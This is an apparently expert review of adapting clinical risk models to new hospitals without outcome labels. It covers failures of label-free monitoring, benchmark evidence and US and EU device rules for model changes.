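A hospital without outcome data can't directly measure whether adaptation has helped. It must rely on indirect signs, such as the model's confidence, and some of these improve as the model gets worse. Most tests designed to expose such failures use network traffic, images or brain recordings. The main exceptions are a monitoring study at seven Toronto hospitals and a study of missing outcomes in eICU.

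### High accuracy without finding anyone

Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients will deteriorate, and an adapted model gives every patient a 1% risk. The model then predicts "no event" for every patient with 99% confidence. This is correct for 95% of patients, but the model misses everyone who deteriorates.

A useful model might give a tenth of patients a risk of 30% and the rest a risk of 2.2%. If these risks are correct, the model catches 60% of deteriorations at an alert threshold of 15%. Its average confidence is only 95%, so anyone who uses average confidence to estimate accuracy will prefer the model that finds no one. True accuracy would give the same ranking, because the useful model is right for only 91% of patients if each alert counts as a prediction of deterioration. Entropy minimisation can produce a model that finds no one, because it pushes risks below 50% towards zero.

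More elaborate estimates have the same weakness. Garg and colleagues proposed one called average thresholded confidence in 2022. If the model is 95% accurate on source patients, the developer finds the confidence level that it exceeds for 95% of them, say 70%. The estimated accuracy at the target hospital is the share of patients there for whom the model's confidence is above that level. A model that is 99% confident about everyone gets an estimate of 100%. Another common estimate uses the agreement between two separately trained models, but two models that predict "no event" for everyone agree perfectly.

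Estimating sensitivity would expose this model, because a model that flags nobody has an estimated sensitivity of zero, however confident it is. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that estimates sensitivity, precision and AUROC as well as accuracy. It uses labelled source data to correct the model's confidence separately for each class, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In tests on photographs and medical images, it reduced the estimation error by 43% for real-world classification tasks. MOVAL is mainly for changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner. It can't detect that patients with the same data now have a different risk.

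The Brier score can also favour a useless prediction, even though it uses real outcomes. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) tests a mortality model on eICU patients. The model scored 0.174, which is worse than the 0.105 from predicting the average death rate for everyone. Yet the tenth of stays with the highest predicted risk included 40% of the deaths. The model overestimated risk because its training gave deaths extra weight.

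### Sixteen adaptation variants on network traffic

Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026), in *The dashboard says “perfect”*, audited adaptation and monitoring methods on programs that detect attacks on computer networks. They trained detectors on traffic recorded in 2017 and tested them on traffic from 2018, then did the reverse. Each detector sorted connections into harmless traffic and six kinds of attack. The researchers used no labels from the test year to train, adapt or choose between models.

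The detectors had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the seven classes) of 0.96 to 0.99 on their own year's traffic and 0.21 to 0.44 on the other year's. The table shows some of the sixteen variants.

| Model and method | 2017 to 2018 | 2018 to 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, no adaptation | 0.318 | 0.372 |
| Boosted trees, quantile alignment | 0.424 | 0.226 |
| Boosted trees, EM correction | 0.295 | 0.220 |
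| Neural network, no adaptation | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Neural network, new normalisation statistics | 0.236 | 0.361 |
| Neural network, entropy minimisation with balance term | 0.204 | 0.398 |
| Neural network, quantile alignment and entropy minimisation with balance term | 0.502 | 0.319 |

No variant beat the unadapted trees in both directions. Quantile alignment gave the trees their best result in one direction and one of the worst in the other. The network with both alignment and entropy minimisation beat the unadapted network in both directions, and so did a version that used the source year's class proportions in place of the balance term. Ahmed and colleagues' table therefore doesn't quite match their description of every gain as reversing with the direction. Adaptation helped the weaker starting model, the network, but a user who had started with the trees could not have relied on it.

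The EM correction failed because the attacks themselves had changed. It estimated that 75% of the 2018 traffic was harmless, when the true share was 28.5%, and it estimated shares near zero for three kinds of attack that each made up 14.2%. Training on the model's own confident predictions didn't help either. At least 92% of those predictions were "harmless", and none were for five of the seven classes.

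The worst model was a neural network that classified all traffic as harmless. Average thresholded confidence put its accuracy at 1.000 in all six trials that included it, but its true accuracy was 0.285 in one direction and 0.449 in the other. It also had the highest agreement with a second model. In twelve trials, the estimates were used to select the best variant. Average thresholded confidence never selected the right one, and in six trials it selected a model that missed every attack. Agreement selected the best variant twice and a model that missed every attack in three trials.

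### The conformal abstention rate

Only one statistic that needs no labels behaved correctly in all twelve trials. It comes from conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of plausible classes instead of a single answer:

1. For each class, the developer takes labelled source cases and finds the probability that the model gives to the correct class in at least 90% of them. This is the class's cut-off.
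2. For a new case, the set contains every class whose probability reaches its cut-off.
3. If the set contains exactly one class, the program accepts it. If it contains several classes or none, the program abstains and passes the case to a person.

The program abstained on about 10% of cases from the detectors' own year. On the other year's cases, that share rose to 42–85% for the unadapted trees and 59–97% for variants that used transformed inputs.

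However, the method's formal guarantee failed. The sets should have contained the correct class 90% of the time, but one variant's did so only 1.6% of the time. Abstaining also did not always make the accepted answers safe. The unadapted trees were right on about 98% of accepted cases in one direction but only 42% in the other.

All twelve trials involved a severe loss of performance. They show that the rate rises when a model fails badly, but not how often it would rise after harmless changes. The published rates are also for tree models, not the neural network that missed every attack.

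A clinical risk model would give a less clear signal, because it separates patients much less well than these detectors separated traffic from their own year. Suppose a calibrated model has an AUROC of 0.80, 5% of patients have the event, and the scores follow a bell curve both in patients with the event and in those without. The prediction set would include "event" for patients with a risk of about 2% or more, and "no event" for those with a risk of about 11% or less. The program would abstain for the roughly 44% of patients in between, even at the source hospital.

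If adaptation pushed every predicted risk down to 1%, every prediction set would contain only "no event", and the abstention rate would fall to zero. An alarm triggered only by a rise in that rate would miss the failure, so a hospital should monitor for changes in both directions. To do this, it needs only the two cut-offs from the developer, but these were set for the original model and may be wrong for an adapted one.

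### What should carry over to hospitals

The flaw in the confidence estimates should apply fully to clinical risk models, because it comes from how the estimates are calculated, not from network traffic. Rare events make it worse, since a model that predicts "no event" for everyone is right most of the time. Agreement between models is no safer in a hospital. In the earlier example where prompt treatment halved deaths among patients with high lactate, two models trained on the source hospital's records would agree, and both would predict twice the true risk.

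The size of the losses probably won't carry over to hospitals, because attackers change their tools on purpose, while sepsis in one city resembles sepsis in another. The audit also covered only one pair of datasets, with at most three runs per setting, and left out SAR and CoTTA. It gives no reason to expect the abstention rate to be reliable on health records, where nobody seems to have tested it in this way. The rate also depends only on the inputs and the model, so it can't reveal a change in treatment that leaves the measurements the same.

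Ahmed and colleagues conclude that information about the new classes requires labels. A small labelled sample can reveal the crudest failure, in which the model misses every event. If a hospital checks the outcomes of 100 randomly chosen patients and finds five events, a model that normally catches 60% would miss all five only 1% of the time. Confirming a drop in sensitivity from 60% to 50% would take hundreds of events. For either check, staff have to review records, and the hospital has to wait until the outcomes are known.

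### Monitoring at seven Toronto hospitals

The Toronto study by Subasri and colleagues offers more encouraging evidence, from the clinical records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards between 2010 and 2020. Their monitor checks whether the model's predictions for recent patients are distributed differently from its predictions for source patients, rather than estimating accuracy. They fitted the shift detector on 10,000 source patients, but the comparison uses only predictions, so a developer could provide a list of predicted risks in place of the records.

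The monitor detected differences between age groups under 65 and the rest, and among patients who came from nursing homes or other acute hospitals, but not between men and women. It also detected a shift when a model moved from community to academic hospitals, but not the other way round. For Covid-19, it found no shift when comparing the whole period with earlier years, but a 14-day moving window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A monitor that averages over too long a period can therefore miss a short crisis.

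The model did not always perform worse after a detected shift. After the move from community to academic hospitals, the AUROC fell by 0.05 for older patients. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07 but the AUPRC fell by 0.26. Staff can use the monitor to decide when to check the model, but they need patient outcomes to learn whether its performance has changed.

Subasri and colleagues also used the monitor to decide when to retrain the model. They got the best results by updating every 120 days, using the previous 60 days of patients to allow for late outcomes, and only when the monitor found a shift. This did better than updating at fixed intervals. Training for longer made the model overfit recent patients and forget what it had learned before. The updates used recorded outcomes, so these results are not evidence that adaptation works without recorded outcomes.

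The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the locked model during Covid-19, which is hard to believe. Since an AUROC can't exceed 1, the locked model would have had to score 0.56 or less, but the mortality model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the reported diagnosis groups. The figure may be an error or refer to something else.

Staff also have to find out why the data changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which customers will leave. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less or because a broken database join fills in zeros. When behaviour had changed, reweighting old customers to match the new data estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01. When the join had failed, the estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming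 that nothing had changed. A hospital has the same problem if lactate results stop arriving from the laboratory, because a missing result normally suggests that nobody suspected shock. The safeguard is to monitor the data feeds separately, which takes work from the hospital's IT staff, and to suspend adaptation until they have ruled out a fault.

### Brain recordings and methods without gradient steps

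Lee and colleagues tested TENT, SHOT and T3A on four pretrained models that interpret brain recordings. They used five clinical datasets, none of them health records, for tasks such as detecting seizures and identifying sleep stages. No patient appeared in both the training and test groups.

TENT and SHOT, which change the network's weights with gradient steps, often made the models worse. T3A, which only replaces the final classifier's prototypes, was generally more stable. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, when models originally trained on scalp recordings had to identify sleep stages from ear sensors.

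| Model | TENT | SHOT | T3A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBraMod | −6.4 | −6.5 | +4.8 |
| TFM-Tokenizer | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| REVE-Base | −3.2 | −1.8 | +3.7 |
| REVE-Large | −1.8 | −6.8 | +2.2 |

T3A's largest average gain was 18.9 points, for seizure detection. Much of that gain may come from flagging more recordings, since the REVE models' balanced accuracy rose on this task while their AUROC stayed level or fell slightly. On a dataset of normal and abnormal recordings, all three methods made performance worse.

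T3A was the only method in the benchmark without gradient steps, so the benchmark can't show that avoiding them made it stable, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. On health records, T3A lowered the AUROC of the ventilation model at both Site A and Site B. Avoiding gradient steps may limit the damage, but the adapted model still needs to be checked. The benchmark did not measure calibration.

### Choosing a learning rate without outcomes

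TAMER's results depended on the learning rate, and a hospital without outcome data can't tell which rate is best. Published results can hide this problem when a method's settings are chosen using the test labels, because they then show how the method performs with ideal settings that the hospital couldn't identify. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) found only two papers that had chosen settings without target labels, and notes that an earlier evaluation used the test labels to choose each method's settings.

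A badly chosen learning rate can ruin a model quickly. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) ran TENT with a high learning rate on slightly noisy photographs. After a few steps, the model assigned every photograph to the same class.

The developer can reduce this risk by choosing the rate before delivery, using outcomes from several hospitals left out of training, but few developers have data from enough hospitals. Running a frozen copy of the model in parallel is another safeguard and takes little computing time. In the opening example, the frozen copy would still flag a tenth of patients while the adapted model flagged none, and staff would see the difference the same day. But a difference does not show which model is right, so the hospital needs a rule for what to do, such as going back to the frozen copy until an audit sample is ready.

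Schirmer and colleagues offer a stopping rule that needs no labels from the new site. It treats a prediction as a probable error if the model's uncertainty is above a cut-off. In simplified form, the rule is

error now ≥ share of uncertain cases now − share of source cases that were uncertain but right.

If 30% of new cases are uncertain, and 8% of source cases were uncertain but right, the error is at least 22%. The program subtracts a margin for chance from this figure and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the source error by more than a set tolerance. In tests on photographs and satellite images, the alarm did not go off when performance was acceptable. It went off within 25 steps after a severe shift, and it also went off for the collapsed model.

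The rule needs 1,000 labelled source cases at the new site to recalculate the cut-off each time the model changes, and a strictly source-free hospital would not have them. Its alarm comes later than one based on real outcomes. It also relies on an assumption about how well uncertainty identifies errors, which can only be checked with labels. Uncertainty worked badly for T3A, so the team had to use the distance to the nearest prototype instead.

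The tolerances in these experiments would also be too loose for rare events. The team allowed the error rate to rise by five percentage points. At an event rate of 5%, a model that identifies no cases has an error rate of 5%, so the alarm could never go off. A version based on the Brier score allowed a rise of 0.01. In the opening example, the useful model scores 0.041 and the useless one 0.049, so that alarm would not go off either. A hospital would have to monitor sensitivity instead or set a much smaller tolerance, which would mean more false alarms or a longer wait for an alarm.

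### Small or unrepresentative batches

At an event rate of 5%, a batch of 64 patients contains about three patients with the event on average, and about one batch in 27 contains none. A batch of 16 contains none 44% of the time. Methods that estimate averages or class proportions from such small batches adapt largely to random variation. A batch can also be unrepresentative for reasons other than chance, for example because most patients who arrive at night come through the emergency department.

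Larger batches are only a partial remedy. Lee and colleagues compared batches of 64, 128 and 256 brain recordings and found that larger batches sometimes reduced the harm from TENT and SHOT but brought no consistent gains. Batch size had little effect on T3A.

The program can leave the model unchanged, including the source hospital's normalisation statistics, until it has data from enough patients. But a unit that admits five patients a day needs about 51 days to reach 256, and by then the season or the staff's habits may have changed.

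### Harm to some groups of patients

A model can get much worse for a minority of patients without its average performance falling. If its sensitivity falls from 60% to 20% for a tenth of patients and rises from 60% to 65% for the rest, overall sensitivity rises slightly, to 60.5% (assuming the event is equally common in both groups). *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate medical AI, warns that stable averages can hide such changes and recommends monitoring each group separately.

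The Toronto data include large losses of this kind. After the number of BNP tests changed at one hospital, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases. After the change in D-dimer testing, it fell by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases. The published standard deviations, mostly 0.03 to 0.06, appear to come from repeated training runs, so they don't include the chance variation from having few patients in a group.

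Those losses came from shifts in the data, not from adaptation. A chest X-ray study provides evidence that the choice of adaptation also matters. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compares different classifiers attached to the same frozen network, with results broken down by race, sex and the angle of the image. Classifiers that used the network's early layers had the largest performance gaps between groups, even though those layers carried the least information about race. Removing such information from a model therefore does not guarantee equal performance. The classifiers were trained on labelled images, so the study is only indirect evidence about adaptation without outcome labels.

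The safeguard is to audit a sample with enough patients from each group. To estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs about 92 patients who had the event. At an event rate of 5%, that means checking around 1,800 patients in every group, which a small hospital may not be able to do for any group except the largest.

### Outcomes recorded only for tested patients

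An audit can mislead if the hospital knows the outcome only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, studied this problem in eICU data. They trained a model at one hospital to predict abnormal test results, such as a raised BNP, and estimated its error at three hospitals with different patients.

The method starts with the usual weight for covariate shift, which is 5 for a type of patient five times as common at the target hospital as at the source. If doctors tested only half of the source patients of that type, each tested patient also represents an untested one, so the weight doubles to 10. A second model predicts the error from the patient's data, which makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in the weights.

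In a test on real eICU patients with simulated outcomes, where the true error was known, the method had the least bias at the three hospitals. With real test results, the uncorrected error from the source hospital was well below the method's estimate for BNP at two of the hospitals and for low blood oxygen at one. A hospital that relied on the uncorrected figure would probably expect too much of the model. But nobody knows the results of tests that doctors never ordered, so the study can't confirm which estimate was right.

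The calculation needs labelled source records, so the developer would have to run it, using data on the target hospital's patients. It also assumes that the recorded data explain which patients doctors test, and that patients with the same data have the same risk at both hospitals. Neither assumption can be checked with the available data. When the researchers violated either assumption in simulations, all the methods became biased.

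A more direct safeguard is to test a random sample of patients whether or not a doctor suspects anything. This removes the bias for those patients, but it means taking blood from people who may not need the test and probably requires ethics approval.

### Alerts that change the outcomes

Recalibrating a model on outcomes that its alerts have improved can switch the alerts off. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of dying without extra treatment, and the alert threshold is 30%. Staff respond to the alerts, and 20 patients die instead of 40. Recalibrating on these outcomes lowers the predicted risk to 20%, below the threshold, so the alerts stop and deaths go back up to 40.

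Adaptation that doesn't use outcomes is also subject to feedback loops, because the tests and treatments that follow an alert enter the record as inputs. The program then adapts to data that its own alerts helped to produce. Subasri and colleagues list feedback loops as a risk of updating models, but their experiments used past records, so the alerts could not affect patients. None of the adaptation experiments on health records measured the effect.

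A hospital could withhold alerts for a random share of patients and adapt the model using only their data. Those patients would lose the benefit of the alerts, and the lower mortality in Kaiser's programme suggests that the loss could be serious. A silent trial before the alerts go live avoids this, but it can't show what happens afterwards. Recording every alert and the response to it is easier, and it lets analysts correct for treatment later if they know why staff treated some patients and not others.

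### Scores that depend on earlier patients

If a model keeps the updates it made on earlier patients, the same patient can get a different risk score depending on who was admitted before. A doctor who later asks why a score was low may get no useful answer, because the version of the model that produced it no longer exists. Accumulated updates can also make the model less accurate, as when AdaTTT's AUROC declined under continued updates.

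Resetting the weights after each patient removes most of this dependence but not always all of it. In Lu and Nemati's comparison, the methods that use batch statistics still took them from a buffer of recent patients. If a run of sicker patients raises the buffer's averages, a severely ill patient can appear average and get a lower predicted risk.

To make scores independent of earlier patients, the hospital has to hold the normalisation statistics constant as well as reset the weights. It then loses any benefit from learning about its patients as a group. If it keeps the changes instead, it should save each version of the model with the scores it produced, which takes storage and creates more files that may contain patient information.

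A model can use a patient's new data without changing its weights. *ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model for intensive care, which reprocesses each patient's record every hour to predict when vital signs will cross the average level in the training data. On eICU, including data from later hours raised the AUROC by 0.073 to 0.153 compared with forecasts of the same period made at hour 6. On MIMIC-IV, with the same weights, the later data improved the forecasts in eight of nine comparisons. These crossings are not clinical emergencies, and much of the gain may come simply from knowing the patient's latest value. But the forecasts improved without any change to the model that could affect the next patient.

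## Who may change a deployed model, and under what rules

A hospital that has tested an adaptation may still need a regulator's permission to use it. Medical-device rules apply only if the model qualifies as a medical device, but they cover the whole program that produces the risk score, so changing the intercept or adding a module that alters the inputs can matter as much as changing the weights.

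### Which risk models are devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software must meet all four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
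2. It uses ordinary medical information, such as a single laboratory result.
3. It gives clinicians recommendations, not a specific diagnosis or directive.
4. Clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Hospital alert models usually fail at least one of these criteria. FDA lists any software as a device if it uses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a clinician. It also lists software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to find deteriorating patients, much as Kaiser's model does. Explaining the score better would not change this classification, because FDA assumes clinicians have too little time to review the basis of an urgent alert.

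FDA is more lenient with models that predict further ahead. It does not intend to enforce the device requirements for a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a BNP test, but it will regulate the same program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Similarly, FDA is more lenient with a program that predicts one-year mortality after a lung transplant than with one that predicts in-hospital mortality from near real-time measurements to guide immediate care. The Toronto model, which predicts death within two weeks, falls between these examples.

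The distinction between a single result and a pattern is also unclear. Several troponin readings over 24 hours count as a pattern, but a daily set of routine blood tests for a patient on intravenous fluids does not.

FDA classifies software by what it does, regardless of who built it. A sepsis alert is therefore a device function whether it comes from a record vendor such as Epic or from the hospital's own data team. The guidance doesn't address whether a hospital must seek authorisation for a model it built for itself. FDA's registration rules exempt licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for their own practice, but it is unclear whether a health system with 21 hospitals could rely on this exemption. The guidance is not binding, and a model that fits the description of a device may be in use without authorisation.

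### Changes authorised in advance

The manufacturer of an authorised device normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. For the highest-risk devices, a change generally needs approval if it affects safety or effectiveness at all. A law passed in December 2022 created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission.

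FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. It reissues a text from December 2024, under which a plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance expected after it. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

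A plan that lets hospitals adjust a model's intercept might limit the change in log-odds to between −1 and +1. The protocol could require 100 local patients with the event, half of them held back for testing. The new intercept could be rejected if the number of predicted events in the test half differs from the actual number by more than 20%. The impact assessment would have to cover extra false alarms and the danger of recalibrating on outcomes that earlier alerts had improved.

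The guidance covers both manual changes, which involve human review or decisions, and automatic changes, which the software makes by itself. According to Healthcare Dive, the plan should state which kind it uses and whether a change will be the same on every device or vary by clinical site or patient. Adapting a model to one hospital is therefore possible in principle. However, FDA also wants test data that generally come from several sites not used for training. Such data suit a model released everywhere better than one tuned to a single hospital, where the obvious test is on other patients from that hospital.

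Planned changes must be specific and testable, so a plan to "improve the model with local data" would be too vague. Joint principles from the US, UK and Canadian regulators, published by the MHRA as *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning enabled medical devices*, also require changes to stay within the device's original intended use.

If the manufacturer doesn't follow the plan, or can't because retraining fails or the new version misses a pass mark, FDA treats this as a deviation. A significant change made outside the plan probably needs a new submission, and releasing it without one can lead to product seizure or an injunction. The manufacturer should tell users in the product's labelling that a plan exists and, where appropriate, what has changed and how the current version performs.

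### A new intercept, an input module and temporary weights

Under FDA's rules, a weight change needs no new submission if an authorised plan covers it, or if it is too minor to affect safety or effectiveness significantly. The manufacturer must still document the change. Gotfrid and colleagues' claim on their InputAdapter poster that "any weight change triggers a new approval cycle" therefore doesn't fit the rules, though it is roughly right for a device without a plan, because retraining that noticeably changes predictions will usually be significant. They also argue that their method needs no recertification because the weights stay the same. This doesn't fit the rules either, because they concern changes to the device, which can change a great deal even with fixed weights.

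A new intercept is the simplest example. If a hospital raised the log-odds by 0.44 and kept an alert threshold of 15%, staff would start getting alerts for patients whose original risk was as low as 10.2%. This change could well be significant, even though the model's weights stay the same. It is also a good candidate for a plan because it is easy to describe and test in advance.

The guidance is for manufacturers, and it doesn't settle what happens when a hospital corrects a purchased model's output in its own software. Choosing an alert threshold, which Epic leaves to its customers, looks like ordinary use of the product, but replacing its probabilities with new ones looks more like altering it. If the manufacturer offered the intercept as a setting, with an authorised range and instructions, the hospital would have a stronger case that changing it was ordinary use.

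An input module such as InputAdapter is harder to defend as "no change". It is a trained network that can reorder patients by risk, and clinicians see only the combined result, so the module and the frozen model together are best regarded as a modified device. A plan could specify the module's design, the local data it needs and the tests it must pass. But describing in advance what the module will do to each measurement would be difficult, and FDA has not said whether good test results would make up for that. Converting creatinine from one unit to another is different because it only supplies the input the developer specified.

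AdaTTT's temporary weights, which last for one prediction, fit the guidance least well. If the updating procedure was part of the device that FDA first authorised, one could argue that nothing changes afterwards, because the same fixed procedure runs for every patient. One could also treat each update as an automatic, patient-specific change that a plan should describe. The second reading is hard to apply in practice because no one can test each temporary version before it produces a score, while the patient's outcome is still unknown. The manufacturer could test the procedure on past patients and limit how far a prediction may move, but the guidance doesn't make clear whether this is enough. Under either reading, adding the procedure to a device already on the market would be a significant change.

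### Vent.io

Vent.io, a neural network from the University of California San Diego, is one of the few clinical risk models with a published change protocol. It makes the same hourly ventilator predictions as AdaTTT. Lam, Lu and colleagues trained it on records from 2016 to 2023 (*Development, deployment, and continuous monitoring of a machine learning model*, 2024). In January 2024 they ran it on live records in silent mode, without alerting staff. They also tested it on MIMIC-IV to simulate deployment at a new hospital. A later San Diego study, *Prospective Evaluation of Multimodal Respiratory Failure Prediction* (Lu and Nemati, 2026), used Vent.io as a baseline. The table combines the results.

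| Test of Vent.io | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Diego, held-out past patients | 0.908 | 60% | 81% |
| San Diego, silent run, January 2024 | 0.908 in the abstract | 63% | 85% |
| MIMIC-IV, as delivered | 0.73 | Not reported | Not reported |
| MIMIC-IV, after fine-tuning | 0.873 | Not reported | Not reported |
| San Diego, two medical units, October 2024 to May 2025 | 0.752 | 74% | 37% |

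The protocol requires an AUROC of at least 0.85. At a hospital that already uses the model, staff check its performance over rolling one-month windows. If the AUROC falls below the threshold, they fine-tune the model on patient data and outcomes from the previous four months. At a new hospital, staff first test the model on at least five months of past records. If it fails, they use 80% of those records for fine-tuning and 20% for testing, and the model goes live only if it passes. The protocol is source-free because hospitals don't need the San Diego records to adapt the model, but they do need local outcomes.

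The silent run counted as a pass, although Lam and colleagues attribute the figure of 0.908 to that run in the abstract but to the held-out patients in the results section. The run included 276 intensive-care stays, and only 16 of those patients needed a ventilator. With so few events, a monthly check is very noisy. By a standard approximation that counts each stay once, a model with a true AUROC of 0.88 would fall below 0.85 by chance in about three months out of ten, and a model with a true AUROC of 0.80 would pass in about one month out of four.

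On MIMIC-IV, the AUROC was 0.18 lower than in San Diego. In their slides on AdaTTT, Lu and Nemati put the drop at about 12%, which doesn't match these figures but may refer to the gap between 0.73 and the 0.85 pass mark. Part of the drop may come from missing data. MIMIC-IV lacks ventilator measurements from some wards, so the team could not exclude patients who were already ventilated there before reaching intensive care. Lam and colleagues think this explains why 15.4% of MIMIC-IV patients had the event, compared with 5.1% in San Diego. If so, fine-tuning corrected for missing ventilator data as well as for real differences between hospitals.

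Fine-tuning reached an acceptable AUROC with a quarter of the MIMIC-IV training data. If the team used the protocol's 80/20 split, that was about 7,100 stays. A health system with San Diego's 276 stays a month would need more than two years to collect that many. In five months, it would have about 1,100 for fine-tuning. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the protocol's minimum is enough.

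The protocol also has no legal force by itself. Lam and colleagues modelled it on FDA's guidance but don't report that FDA authorised the model or the plan, and FDA recognises a plan only after reviewing it with a device. The protocol's single pass mark, which is based on AUROC, would probably need to be supplemented, because AUROC doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right, whether the alert threshold still works, or whether the model performs worse for some groups of patients.

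The later results show why the threshold matters. In the two medical units, the model flagged 63% of the patients who did not need a ventilator, compared with 15% in the silent run. Its AUROC of 0.752 was also well below the pass mark and should have prompted retraining, but Lu and Nemati don't mention any retraining or the protocol. The fall is probably due more to which patients they included than to changes over time. They included only patients with a chest X-ray, and a model using only health records scored 0.757 on past patients chosen in the same way. The test was also small. The published rates fit 23 ventilated patients and 166 others, although the paper reports 14 and 233. With 23 events, the 95% interval for the AUROC runs from about 0.63 to 0.87, which includes the pass mark.

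Adding chest X-rays raised the AUROC to 0.86. The 2024 protocol covers only fine-tuning, so a manufacturer with an authorised version of Vent.io couldn't use that protocol to add images.

### The European Union

Two sets of rules matter in the EU, and one of them, the Medical Device Regulation, already applies. It places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must certify such software before sale. The manufacturer generally needs the assessor's approval for later changes that could affect safety or performance. The regulation has no express equivalent of the US plan.

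The AI Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device must be assessed by a notified body. A "substantial modification" to such a system requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the legal requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the technical file do not count as substantial. An intercept adjustment or AdaTTT's temporary updates could fall under this exception if the provider had described them in advance. The provider would still need approval under device law.

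The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to most clinical risk models. They were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Emergency triage systems are on a separate list, and the Commission proposed moving their original date of 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In December 2025, it also proposed leaving most requirements for AI in medical devices to device law.

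A hospital that uses a purchased system is normally a "deployer" under the Act. It must follow the instructions, have trained staff oversee the system and keep its logs. It takes on the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and the conformity assessment, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. Device law already has a similar rule for anyone who modifies a marketed device in a way that may affect its compliance.

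A hospital that sets a new intercept within the provider's instructions should still count as a deployer. A hospital that trains its own input module for a purchased model may well become the provider, because the original assessment did not cover the module. Some adaptations will fall between these cases, since the Act sets no numerical limit on how much a prediction can change before compliance is affected.

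Hospitals that build their own models can use an exemption in the Medical Device Regulation, but they need a quality management system and must show that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. Because no notified body assesses these models, they seem to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category for medical devices, though an emergency triage model could still be high-risk under the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. The exemption doesn't let a hospital transfer its model to another legal entity, such as an independent hospital.
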